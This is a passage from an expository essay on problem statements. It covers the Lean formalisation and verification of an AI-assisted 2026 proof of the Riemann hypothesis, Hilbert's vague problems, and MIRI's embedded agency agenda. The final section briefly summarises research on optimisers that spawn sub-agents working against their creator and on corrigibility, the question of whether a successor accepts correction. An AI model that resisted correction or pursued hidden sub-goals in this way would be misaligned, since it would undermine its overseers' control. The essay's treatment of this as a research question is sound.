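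Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on the meaning of the hypothesis, but it has to be written in a formal language for a computer to work with it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built the theory of the zeta function and related functions in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. In ordinary words, Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean normally have to return something for every input, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary value there. The condition that s is not 1 makes that value irrelevant.

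The statement is short because most of the detail is in the definition of the zeta function, which is easy to get wrong. A newcomer might define the function by the infinite sum alone. Mathlib by convention gives the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge, so this version of the zeta function would be zero at s = 3/4, and anyone could refute the "Riemann hypothesis" in a few lines. Lean would correctly accept the refutation, because the claim is false for the function the newcomer defined.

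Mathlib instead defines the function for all complex numbers and includes a proof that it equals the sum where the sum converges. Loeffler and Stoll used their definitions to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A faulty definition would be unlikely to support all of this. Loeffler and Stoll also mention an earlier formal statement by Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich that is equivalent to theirs. When people write definitions separately and the results agree, as happened with algorithms in 1936, each definition is more likely to capture what everyone meant.

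### What a proof checker cannot check

A proof checker works only from a formal statement and a formal proof, so it can't check whether the statement matches what people have meant by "the Riemann hypothesis" since 1859. One could try to write that meaning down as a second formal statement and have the computer compare the two, but then someone would have to judge whether the second statement was right.

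*MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a full Lean formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry". In Lean, "sorry" marks a missing step in a proof. Within five minutes, another user of the Lean forum pointed to a line whose comment described it as a stub, or placeholder, for the zeta function, so even a complete proof about it would establish nothing about the real zeta function.

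The dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Problems, is subtler. The problem is whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a solution with a proof in Lean. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* describes the proof as logically flawless but says mathematicians were still debating whether it answers the original question. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the result as a forced version of the problem, meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official description, by Charles Fefferman, allows such a force, so the dispute may be less about its wording than about what mathematicians hoped to learn.

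### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He works at Anthropic, an AI company, and found the proof with its model Claude. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that this took about six weeks. He posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, totaling about 17 million lines. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

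Few people had expected a proof so soon. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of the year. After the announcement, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote that people had named this result in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A problem can serve as such a marker only if it has a definite statement.

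*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an independent guide to the code, describes an argument with one very hard estimate, which shows that certain weighted sums over the primes up to x stay below roughly the square root of x throughout long stretches of the number line, and that such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would eventually push the sums over that limit, so no such zeros exist. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs a zero at s with one at 1 − s, which excludes zeros on the other side. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof depends on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a long chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

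Checking the code took about a day. On 12 November, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask when a proof is said to be "checked in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them: is the statement correct, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers all four and certifies that the statement and the proof are correct.

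The first answer relied on work that people had done before there was any proof to check. Alpöge's theorem uses the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined, so he could not choose a more convenient one. For the second answer, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.

The third question is harder than it looks because, in 17 million lines, a theorem could carry the right name and still refer to an altered definition. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement of the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared it with what Alpöge had proved and found an exact match. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026), who helped solve the equation for 42, also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib in use was identical, byte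 for byte, to the official one. His log shows that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean treats every "sorry" as an extra axiom, so a missing step would have appeared in the log.

The fourth question is about the software. The kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs, can have bugs like any other program. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Several of these versions accepted the proof. Two of the other checkers come with formal proofs, assuming only set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

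Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors. Both he and Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for their checks. Nobody has to trust Claude to accept the result, because the kernels are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever runs them, Rubinstein published his scripts, and many other people compiled the code themselves.

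The joint statement certifies only the original Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claims the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions similar to zeta. Sutherland and Rubinstein checked this part as well, and Rubinstein's page explains why the Lean theorems match what number theorists mean by the generalised hypothesis.

This was much faster than the checking of Hales's proof about sphere packing. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on that proof and could only say that they were 99% sure. The computer check that confirmed the proof ran from 2003 to 2014. Alpöge's proof was written in Lean from the start, so nobody had to translate it first.

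### Understanding the proof

Nobody disputes the checks. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted by ENTER.CO, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. Alpöge didn't publish a readable version. According to Hindustan Times, he described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, though he later apologised for a joke about that figure. He acknowledged that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his account of them might make no sense.

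Several mathematicians objected to this. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Neither objected that the theorem might be false. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and many papers had explored what would follow from it, so a bare confirmation added little that they hadn't expected. They wanted the method. Tao had said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution would need new mathematics or a new link between distant areas.

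Rubinstein's page gives an idea of how much work remains. With help from several AI models, he has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of traditional number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright. A reader who wants the complete argument still needs the Lean code. That code may become more manageable. Rubinstein links to a check of a shortened proof from 25 November, and Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team cut the code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Even so, people may not be able to follow the shorter formal proof.

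A few hours after Alpöge's proof was announced, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had written a draft of about 900 pages without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. Its strengths and weaknesses are the opposite of those of Alpöge's proof. It is written in ordinary mathematical prose and Masullo can explain it, but Datta reports that it still had gaps when it came out, and Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it. If Masullo's proof holds up, it may contribute more to number theory than Alpöge's, even though Alpöge's is much more certain.

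### The Clay Institute's rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November, the day after the certification, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules say it will consider paying the million dollars only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians worldwide generally accept the solution. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* gives the same three conditions.

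These rules suit a proof that people have to check by hand. The two years give readers time to find mistakes, and general acceptance shows that enough of them have looked. Software did most of the checking for Alpöge's proof in a day. It is less clear what acceptance should mean when mathematicians believe a theorem but can't yet follow its proof. The rules didn't have to distinguish belief from understanding, because people usually came to believe a proof by understanding it.

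The institute's president, Martin Bridson, acknowledged the difficulty. "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," he said in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He told BBC News that the institute had not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize. Any award would also have to wait until formal verification was complete, which suggests that the institute did not consider the communities' certification sufficient.

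The institute has awarded the prize only once, for the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years writing out the details, and in 2010 the institute offered him the prize, which he declined. The rules therefore allowed an award to someone who had bypassed journals, but by then experts understood his proof thoroughly.

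The rules also allow for slight errors in a problem's wording. If someone finds a counterexample to one of the conjectures, the institute can consider whether it settles the problem or whether the problem survives with a small correction. In the second case, the finder may receive only a smaller award. Lean cannot make that distinction, because the answer depends on what the people who posed the problem cared about.

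Hilbert's eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and the question of whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. His list has no rules for judging when a problem is solved and no institute to apply them, so mathematicians will have to decide for themselves how much of the eighth problem a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would settle.

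## Hilbert's open-ended problems

Several of Hilbert's problems are too loose to state in a formal language. He admitted this when he introduced the 23rd, saying that he had kept the others as definite as he could but wanted to close with "a general problem". In it he recommended a whole branch of mathematics, the calculus of variations, which he thought was underappreciated.

The calculus of variations is used to find the curve or function that minimizes or maximizes some quantity. In his preamble, Hilbert traces the subject to Johann Bernoulli's challenge to find the curve down which an object slides from one point to another in the least time. The answer is an arc of a cycloid. In the 23rd problem, however, Hilbert asks only for further development of the subject's methods, so no theorem could settle the problem. Grattan-Guinness wonders why Hilbert didn't urge the same for every branch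 of mathematics. He thinks Hilbert chose this one because work on the twentieth problem had recently drawn him to it.

### Problems, programmes and foundations

Grattan-Guinness suspects that Hilbert never thought carefully about what a problem is, and proposes separating problems proper from research programmes, foundational examinations and algorithms. He doesn't define these terms or sort the whole list into these categories, but an example of each is easy to find.

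- A problem proper is a question that a proof or a counterexample can settle, such as the third problem, on cutting up polyhedra.
- A research programme is a direction of work with no single result that would complete it, such as the 23rd.
- A foundational examination looks for a secure basis for methods already in use. The fifteenth asks for one for Hermann Schubert's methods of counting geometric figures. Schubert could work out, for example, that two lines usually meet four given lines in space, but his reasoning was not rigorous.
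- A request for an algorithm asks for a procedure, as the tenth does.

The fourth problem also fits best under research programmes, although Grattan-Guinness doesn't single it out. It concerns geometries in which a straight line is a shortest path between two points, but some of Euclid's other axioms fail. For example, if taxis in a city can drive only north–south or east–west, the distance between two places is the north–south distance plus the east–west distance. A straight line is still a shortest path, but no longer the only one. Hilbert knew of Minkowski's family of such geometries and had found another himself. He wrote that it seemed "desirable" to construct the possible geometries and treat them systematically, but he didn't say how much systematic treatment would be enough. His student Georg Hamel began this work in his 1901 dissertation, and Aleksei Pogorelov described a large class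 of the geometries in the 1970s.

### The axioms of physics

Hilbert gave the sixth problem a single sentence in Paris. He wanted axioms for probability, mechanics and the other branches of physics, and then a rigorous study of those sciences based on them. The longer printed text takes his work on geometry as the model. He wanted mathematicians to begin with a few axioms that cover as many physical phenomena as possible, then add others to reach more specialized theories. Each time, they should prove that the new axioms are compatible with the old ones, since physicists rely on experiments and intuition for this. They should also study every logically possible theory, including those that don't describe the real world.

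Hilbert's sixth problem, which asks for axioms for physics, is too broad for anyone to finish, but it also contains two narrower requests. The first is for axioms for probability, along with a rigorous treatment of averages in the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules. The second is to work out the limiting processes that lead "from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua", where a continuum is matter treated as perfectly smooth, as in the usual equations for water or air. Ludwig Boltzmann had indicated such processes but had not made them rigorous.

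Grattan-Guinness doesn't consider the sixth a proper problem and counts it as either no problem or two. He also finds it badly informed. Its title refers to physics, but most of the references are to mechanics, and Hilbert left out electromagnetism, a major research area at the time. Hilbert's Göttingen colleague Emil Wiechert had just surveyed electromagnetism for the unveiling of a statue in June 1899, for which Hilbert also wrote his book on geometry.

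Probability turned out to be the easier part to separate. In 1933 Andrey Kolmogorov published axioms that assign a number P(A) to each event A:

- P(A) is never negative.
- The probability that something or other happens is 1.
- If no two of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, … can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …, even when the list is infinite.

These imply, for instance, that a fair coin tossed forever will come up heads at some point with probability 1. The chance that the first n tosses are all tails is 1/2ⁿ, and the chance of never seeing heads can't be larger than that for any n, so it is zero. Kolmogorov built on measure theory, which did not exist when Hilbert spoke. Henri Lebesgue developed it from 1902 onwards to assign lengths and areas to complicated sets.

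Nobody proved that Kolmogorov's axioms are the right ones, and it's not clear what such a proof would look like. Mathematicians adopted them because the axioms accounted for what people already knew about probability and made new theorems possible. The axioms leave open what a probability is, so people who think of it as a long-run frequency and most of those who think of it as a degree of belief can both use them. Bruno de Finetti, who rejected the third axiom for infinite lists of events, is a well-known exception. Acceptance through use is a weaker test than the one Dehn's proof had to pass, but hardly anyone now disputes that Kolmogorov settled this part of the sixth problem.

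The rest of physics changed too much for Hilbert's request to keep its original meaning. He spoke in August 1900. Max Planck introduced the quantum that December, and Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *David Hilbert (1862–1943)* (2010), Hilbert himself tried to axiomatise the basic principles of physics in 1915, using Gustav Mie's work on electrodynamics and Einstein's theory of gravitation. Mie had hoped to explain particles of matter as features of the electromagnetic field, but quantum mechanics soon superseded that idea. John von Neumann gave axioms for quantum mechanics in 1932, and Arthur Wightman and Rudolf Haag later did much the same for quantum field theory. But physicists have no accepted theory that combines quantum theory with general relativity, so mathematicians can't yet axiomatise physics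 as a whole.

### From colliding spheres to fluids

The request about limiting processes still made sense after these changes, because one can ask what follows from Newton's laws whether or not atoms obey them. In March 2025, Deng, Hani and Ma claimed to have answered it for a gas of N tiny hard spheres that travel in straight lines and bounce off one another without losing energy. Their paper, *Hilbert's sixth problem*, derives two standard sets of fluid equations from this model, one of them a version of the Navier–Stokes equations that includes heat.

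The derivation goes through an equation that Boltzmann proposed in 1872. It doesn't track individual spheres, only the density f of spheres at each position x with each velocity v:

∂f/∂t + v · ∇ₓf = α Q(f)

The left side describes spheres moving freely. On the right, Q(f) counts the spheres that collisions knock into a given velocity, minus those knocked out of it, and α is the rate of collisions. There are two limits to justify. The first requires showing that f describes the spheres ever more accurately as their number goes to infinity and their diameter ε goes to zero. The second requires showing that Boltzmann's equation turns into equations for a fluid as α goes to infinity. The second limit was better understood earlier, partly through Hilbert's own work.

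The first limit, the most concrete request in the sixth problem, lacked a definite statement for 58 years because nobody had specified how fast the spheres should shrink as their number grew. Harold Grad did so in 1958. A moving sphere sweeps out a tube with a cross-section of roughly ε², so in a box of volume 1 it hits about Nε² others per unit of time. Grad's rule is to keep Nε² constant. Kenig writes in *On particles and waves* (2026) that no clear mathematical formulation was possible before Grad's rule.

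Oscar Lanford proved the first limit in 1975, but only for short times. The difficulty is that Boltzmann's equation treats two spheres about to collide as statistically independent, which they no longer are once they have hit each other, directly or through a chain of other spheres. Lanford showed that such repeated collisions don't matter at first. Deriving the fluid equations requires much longer times, because the number of collisions grows without bound in the second limit.

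Deng, Hani and Ma removed the restriction in two papers. The first, from 2024, covers spheres in infinite space, which eventually drift apart and stop colliding. The second covers spheres in a periodic box, where a sphere that leaves on one side comes back on the other and the number of collisions has no upper limit. The proof represents each possible history of collisions as a diagram, which an algorithm cuts into small pieces. Enough of the pieces that contain repeated collisions contribute a factor that shrinks with ε, so their total effect vanishes in the limit.

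The theorem requires the gas to be extremely thin. A million spheres of diameter 0.001 satisfy Grad's rule with α = 1, and they fill about one part in 2,000 of a box of side 1. If the spheres are ten times smaller, there are a hundred times as many, but they fill only a tenth as much of the box. In the limit the fraction they fill is zero, whereas the molecules in water are practically touching. The theorem also restricts the length of time. The product of that time, the collision rate and a bound on the size of the solution must stay well below √(log |log ε|), which grows so slowly that it only reaches 3 when the diameter ε is about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰ of the width of the box. A limit theorem can be correct and important with such a condition, but it gives no estimate of the error for the air in a room.

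Deng and colleagues claim to resolve the sixth problem only "as it pertains to the program" of going from Newton's laws to fluids through Boltzmann's theory. *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, a reply from April 2025, calls their result progress on a narrow front. It argues that a full solution would have to work at all densities and derive the fluid equations directly from the particles, without using Boltzmann's equation. Kenig describes the programme named after Charles Morrey, which takes this direct route, as mathematically more demanding. So far it has succeeded only with extra assumptions, such as artificial random forces.

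Hilbert's sentence doesn't settle which reading is right. He mentioned Boltzmann's work on mechanics but didn't require anyone to use the 1872 equation, and he said nothing about density. The *Comment* also calls for quantum versions of the theory, which he could not have had in mind in August 1900. Its point about density is stronger, because "laws of motion of continua" would ordinarily include those of water.

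Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026 for deriving Boltzmann's equation for thin gases and for work on waves. The International Mathematical Union's announcement, printed in Periodista Digital's *Las Fields Medals de 2026 se otorgan a cuatro de los mejores* (2026), calls his work a major advance in the search for a derivation of the laws of physics, not the end of it. The chairman of his department goes further in the University of Chicago's *UChicago Prof. Yu Deng receives Fields Medal, highest honor in mathematics*, saying that Deng has resolved a fundamental problem that goes back to Hilbert. Kenig, who also works at Chicago, reported in August 2026 that the *Annals of Mathematics* would publish the 2024 paper, but he listed the 2025 paper on fluids only as a preprint. The part of the argument that experts consider hardest had therefore passed peer review at a leading journal, but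 the paper that completes the path to fluids apparently had not yet done so.

### The consistency of arithmetic

The second problem, on the consistency of arithmetic, looks more definite than the sixth, but Hilbert didn't say which methods of proof were allowed. He was convinced that suitable changes to the known methods for irrational numbers would supply a proof. In the 1930s, the answer came to depend on which methods were allowed.

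In 1931 Gödel proved that a consistent system of axioms T can't prove its own consistency, provided that T includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. He constructed a formula G that is true exactly when T has no proof of G. If T proved G, one could verify the proof within T, so T would also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G. One can carry out this reasoning within T, so T proves that if T is consistent, then G holds. If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which is impossible for a consistent T.

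Gerhard Gentzen nevertheless published a consistency proof for the arithmetic of whole numbers in 1936. He attached to each proof an ordinal, a kind of number that continues the counting sequence past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω + 1 and, much later, ω², ω^ω and towers of such powers. The ordinals he needed all lie below ε₀, the first ordinal larger than every such finite tower. He showed that one could turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal, and repeat this forever. But a descending sequence of ordinals always stops, so there is no proof of a contradiction. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the argument relies on the fact that every descent below ε₀ stops, which ordinary arithmetic can't prove.

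Some mathematicians think Gödel answered the second problem in the negative. Others think Gentzen answered it positively, and arguably neither did. By the 1920s Hilbert wanted a "finitary" proof, one limited to reasoning about finite objects in ways nobody could doubt. Gentzen's assumption about ε₀ seems to go beyond that. Gödel wrote in 1931 that his theorem didn't contradict Hilbert's position, because there might be finitary proofs that no formal system of the usual kind can express. Nobody seems to have a clear idea of what such a proof would be like. Hilbert's 1900 text is about the axioms of the real numbers, but Gentzen's proof covers only the whole numbers, so on a strict reading Gentzen answered an easier question than the one Hilbert asked.

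### The equation of the seventh degree

The wording of the thirteenth problem is more exact, yet people still disagree about whether anyone has solved it. Algebraic substitutions turn the general equation of degree seven into

x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0.

The solution of the seventh-degree equation in Hilbert's thirteenth problem depends on three numbers, a, b and c. Hilbert wanted a proof that one can't build this function of three arguments by combining functions of only two. As Grattan-Guinness explains, Hilbert put the question in terms of nomography, a technique for calculating with charts. A chart can handle a function of two arguments, so the question was whether a series of charts could solve the equation.

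Some functions come apart in this way quite easily. Multiplication takes two arguments, but

ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2,

which uses only addition, subtraction and functions of a single number. In 1957 Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold, who was 19, proved that something similar works for every continuous function (roughly, one without sudden jumps). For three arguments, Kolmogorov's version is a sum of seven terms of the form

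Φ(φ₁(a) + φ₂(b) + φ₃(c)),

where the functions Φ and φ are continuous, take one argument each, and may differ from term to term. Hilbert had expected the opposite.

Hilbert's text refers to continuous functions, so on a literal reading he was wrong and the problem is settled. But the functions in Kolmogorov's formula are very irregular and have little to do with algebra. Many mathematicians think Hilbert meant algebraic functions, which are the solutions of polynomial equations whose coefficients depend on the arguments. His 1927 paper on the equation of degree nine supports this view, since it uses algebraic functions throughout. The thirteenth problem is still open for algebraic functions.

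### A tally in November 2026

No institution officially tracks which of Hilbert's problems have been solved. Volunteer encyclopaedia editors maintain the classification that most people come across online. In late November 2026 it stood as follows.

| Status | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved by consensus | 3, 7, 10, 11, 14, 17, 18, 19, 21 | 9 |
| Disputed | 1, 2, 5, 13, 15 | 5 |
| Open | 9, 12, 16, 20, 22 | 5 |
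| Too vague to resolve | 4, 23 | 2 |
| Parts with different statuses | 6, 8 | 2 |

In Hilbert's sixth problem, the part on probability counts as resolved and the part on limiting processes as disputed. For the eighth problem, the editors listed the Riemann hypothesis as unresolved in one place and as possibly solved in 2026 in another.

Others would classify some of these problems differently. Historians often credit Artin and Hasse with solving the ninth in 1927, but it is listed here as open because most number theorists now read "the most general law of reciprocity" as including cases that are still largely conjectural. The 21st, on constructing differential equations with prescribed behaviour, has two readings. Josip Plemelj answered yes to one in 1908 and Andrei Bolibrukh answered no to the other in 1989, so the problem counts as resolved. The fifth and thirteenth count as disputed because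 each has one reading that has been answered and another that hasn't. An ambiguous problem can apparently still count as resolved, as long as someone answers every reading that people care about.

### Why some vague problems were productive

People seem to make the most progress on a vague problem when it contains a precise part they can work on separately. Hilbert's sixth problem is the clearest case. Probability could be studied apart from the rest, and within about three decades Kolmogorov had the tools he needed from measure theory. The question about gases had tools early on but no exact statement. After Grad supplied one, Lanford proved a first theorem within 17 years. The request to axiomatise all of physics lacked both tools and an exact statement. Physicists and mathematicians did produce axioms for particular theories, but it's hard to find any that they owed to Hilbert's list.

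The 23rd problem, on the calculus of variations, never had a precise part, but the field flourished. Marston Morse used it to study the shapes of spaces, and engineers now use a descendant of it, optimal control theory, to plan the paths of spacecraft. The field already had plenty of definite problems, including the 19th and 20th on Hilbert's list, so its success is consistent with his warning that anyone who looks for methods without a definite problem in mind "seeks for the most part in vain". The 23rd may have added little beyond encouragement. The fourth problem had fewer related definite problems and led to a much smaller literature.

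The second problem is harder to explain because in 1900 it had neither a precise part nor a suitable technique, and the methods Hilbert recommended were not the ones that worked. Showing that no proof leads to a contradiction requires treating proofs as mathematical objects, and hardly anyone had tools for that. Hilbert returned to the problem around 1917 and spent much of the next decade developing such tools with Paul Bernays and other collaborators. Gödel's theorem and Gentzen's proof both depend on an exact notion of a formal proof. So an agenda can succeed even if its entries start out without exact statements, but in this case Hilbert, who posed the problem, did much of the work of making it exact, and he had Göttingen's resources behind him.

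## The embedded agency list and how it was used

Most entries on the embedded agency list, much like Hilbert's second problem, began without an exact statement or a suitable technique. Demski and Garrabrant name ten open problems near the start of their paper, mostly in a sentence each, and spend the rest explaining why they are hard.

### The entries

The decision theory heading covers how an agent should choose. In the simplest model, the agent has a function that gives the reward for each action, and it picks the action with the highest reward. Emmy, the agent inside her own world, has no such function. She will take only one action, and which one she takes is a fact about the world. One open problem, logical counterfactuals, is how Emmy can work out what would happen if she took some action when she can already prove that she'll take a different one. Another concerns worlds that contain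 copies of Emmy, or someone who predicts her reliably. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, it isn't obvious whether each should choose as if it controlled both. A third problem is logical updatelessness. Dai's updateless decision theory suits an agent that is uncertain about events but knows every logical truth, and nobody knows how to extend it properly to an agent that has to work those truths out.

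Embedded world-models are descriptions of the world that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. One problem in this category is logical uncertainty, the problem of combining logic with probability. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's earlier agenda, give the example of someone who knows exactly how an elaborate machine works but can't tell which of two chutes a ball will come out of, because tracing the ball's path is too much work. Standard probability theory doesn't account for this kind of ignorance. Multi-level modelling is the problem of using several descriptions of the same world, such as one in terms of tables and one in terms of atoms, and moving smoothly between them. An ontological crisis happens when an agent discovers that the world isn't made of the things its model or its goal refers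 to. For example, an agent told to make diamond, defined as a certain arrangement of atoms, might learn quantum physics and then have to decide what counts as an atom.

Robust delegation is the problem of building a successor more intelligent than yourself that still serves your goals. Demski and Garrabrant name three entries under it:

- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, is the problem of how to trust an agent much smarter than you. You can't check in advance everything it will do, because if you could, it wouldn't be smarter.
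- Value learning is the successor's task of finding out what its predecessor wants, when the predecessor is less intelligent and its wishes are inconsistent.
- Corrigibility is the problem of getting the successor to accept changes to itself, even though a changed successor might no longer pursue its present goals.

Vingean reflection faces the Löbian obstacle. By Gödel's theorem, an agent that relies on a formal system can't prove that system consistent, so it can't prove this about a successor that uses the same system either. The agent therefore can't prove its successor's thinking sound by arguing that the two think the same way and that its own thinking is sound.

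Subsystem alignment has a single "big open problem", which is to build an optimiser (a process that searches for whatever scores best) that doesn't produce other optimisers that work against it. Suppose an agent that wants to save the world starts a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent may propose plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more. The same thing can happen by accident, because a search through a rich enough set of programs may find one that is itself an optimiser. Demski and Garrabrant suggest treating the intentional and accidental cases separately, or starting with a restricted kind of optimisation such as induction (predicting new observations from old ones).

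It is hard to say exactly how many entries the list has. The short descriptions give three for decision theory, but the decision theory section opens with seven, including extortion and coordination between agents. Some entries could also go under other headings. Alexei, who is outside his game, could have an ontological crisis if his goal referred to things the game turned out not to contain. Demski and Garrabrant say the complications behind their headings are not a partition. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts, and a world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, which would leave her without clean input and output channels. They called their paper an "informal survey of obstacles", so they probably didn't care much about an exact count. Grattan-Guinness questioned whether there were 25 Hilbert problems, even though Hilbert numbered them.

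### The agenda of 2014

Soares and Fallenstein had posed most of these problems four years earlier, in a form closer to Hilbert's. They chose only problems they considered tractable, meaning "concrete" and open to immediate progress. They also required that few people were working on each problem, that solving it would help with aligned systems in particular, and that it could not safely be left to future AI systems. The agenda contains fourteen "technical problems" and one "philosophical problem", each set apart from the main text and followed by a reference to a longer discussion.

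One of the fourteen problems is almost a yes-or-no question: can a utility function (the score an agent tries to maximise) make an agent switch its preferences on demand, without giving it any reason to cause or prevent the switch? Once someone has defined the terms, a proof could settle this.

Most of the other problems call for a definition. Ray Solomonoff gave a good example of one in 1964. He imagined an agent that sees one bit at a time from an environment outside it and has to predict the next. He specified which environments are possible (all the computable ones), how much weight each deserves (more for simpler ones), and how to score the agent (by its predictions). Soares and Fallenstein want the same three things specified for an agent inside its environment, and call this problem naturalized induction. Solomonoff's work shows what form the answer should take but not how to recognise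 the right one. Their problem about logical priors has a similar weakness. They want a "satisfactory" way to assign initial probabilities to logical statements, but admit that it isn't yet clear which properties are desirable or even possible.

Soares and Fallenstein use the history of computer chess to explain what they hoped to gain. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and replies. The whole tree is too large to build, but his description showed what a chess program has to do. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence. They thought progress on their problems was possible in the near future but were less sure that anyone could fully solve them.

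The 2018 list therefore gave up the separate statements and the explicit tests for choosing problems, but not a set of exact statements, because MIRI never had many. In *I actually have some understanding of what MIRI's Agent Foundations work is*, a discussion of the opening post, Garrabrant says that mainly the packaging changed. The old agenda presented the problems as a collection of things MIRI wished it understood about aligning AI, while the new list presents them as parts of one central mystery. Some of the content changed too. Subsystem alignment has no statement of its own in 2014, and the 2014 problem of getting an agent to have a low impact on the world has no entry in 2018.

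Hilbert used definite problems to draw people into his programme, while Demski and Garrabrant put the programme first. The 2014 agenda was probably easier to use for someone who wanted to work on a single problem. But its problems weren't fully separable either. Soares and Fallenstein thought that naturalized induction and counterfactual reasoning would both need a theory of logical uncertainty first.

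### The case for informality

MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the essay that closes the series, gives two reasons for presenting the problems as puzzles. First, when researchers justify a problem by its usefulness for safety, readers tend to connect it directly to some future accident. Demski and Garrabrant weren't imagining, for example, that an AI system would cause harm by being "too Bayesian", or that anyone would write one in second-order logic. Second, they think people who focus on practical impact want firm conclusions early and so are more tempted to build on shaky premises, while curious people are more likely to go back and check them.

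The second reason is also an argument against exact statements, although Demski and Garrabrant don't present it as one. An exact statement has to use some set of concepts, and they believe the present concepts of agency are the wrong ones. People could work for years on a precise problem stated in those concepts without learning anything about embedded agents.

Soares (2018), writing as MIRI's executive director, made the fuller case in *2018 update* that November. He calls the goal deconfusion, which means being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. If infinity plus 8 is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 is zero. Soares was confused about this at ten, and says that the best mathematicians of 1700 were too. Cantor's work removed the confusion. He counted two collections as the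 same size if their members can be paired off. Under this definition, adding eight members to an infinite list doesn't change its size, and there is no general rule for subtracting one infinite size from another. A ten-year-old can now learn this from someone else without having to discover it.

Soares thinks that AI alignment work is still at the stage before Cantor. He suspects, for instance, that some dangers arise only when a system reasons about the real world. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, reasons only about a board, and extra computing power wouldn't change that. An ancient hunter-gatherer who believed the forest was full of spirits was reasoning about the real world, despite being wrong about almost everything in the forest. Soares can't say what distinguishes the two cases, and he suspects that his own questions about it are confused. He writes that "precisely naming a problem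 is half the battle", and that nobody can yet name this one.

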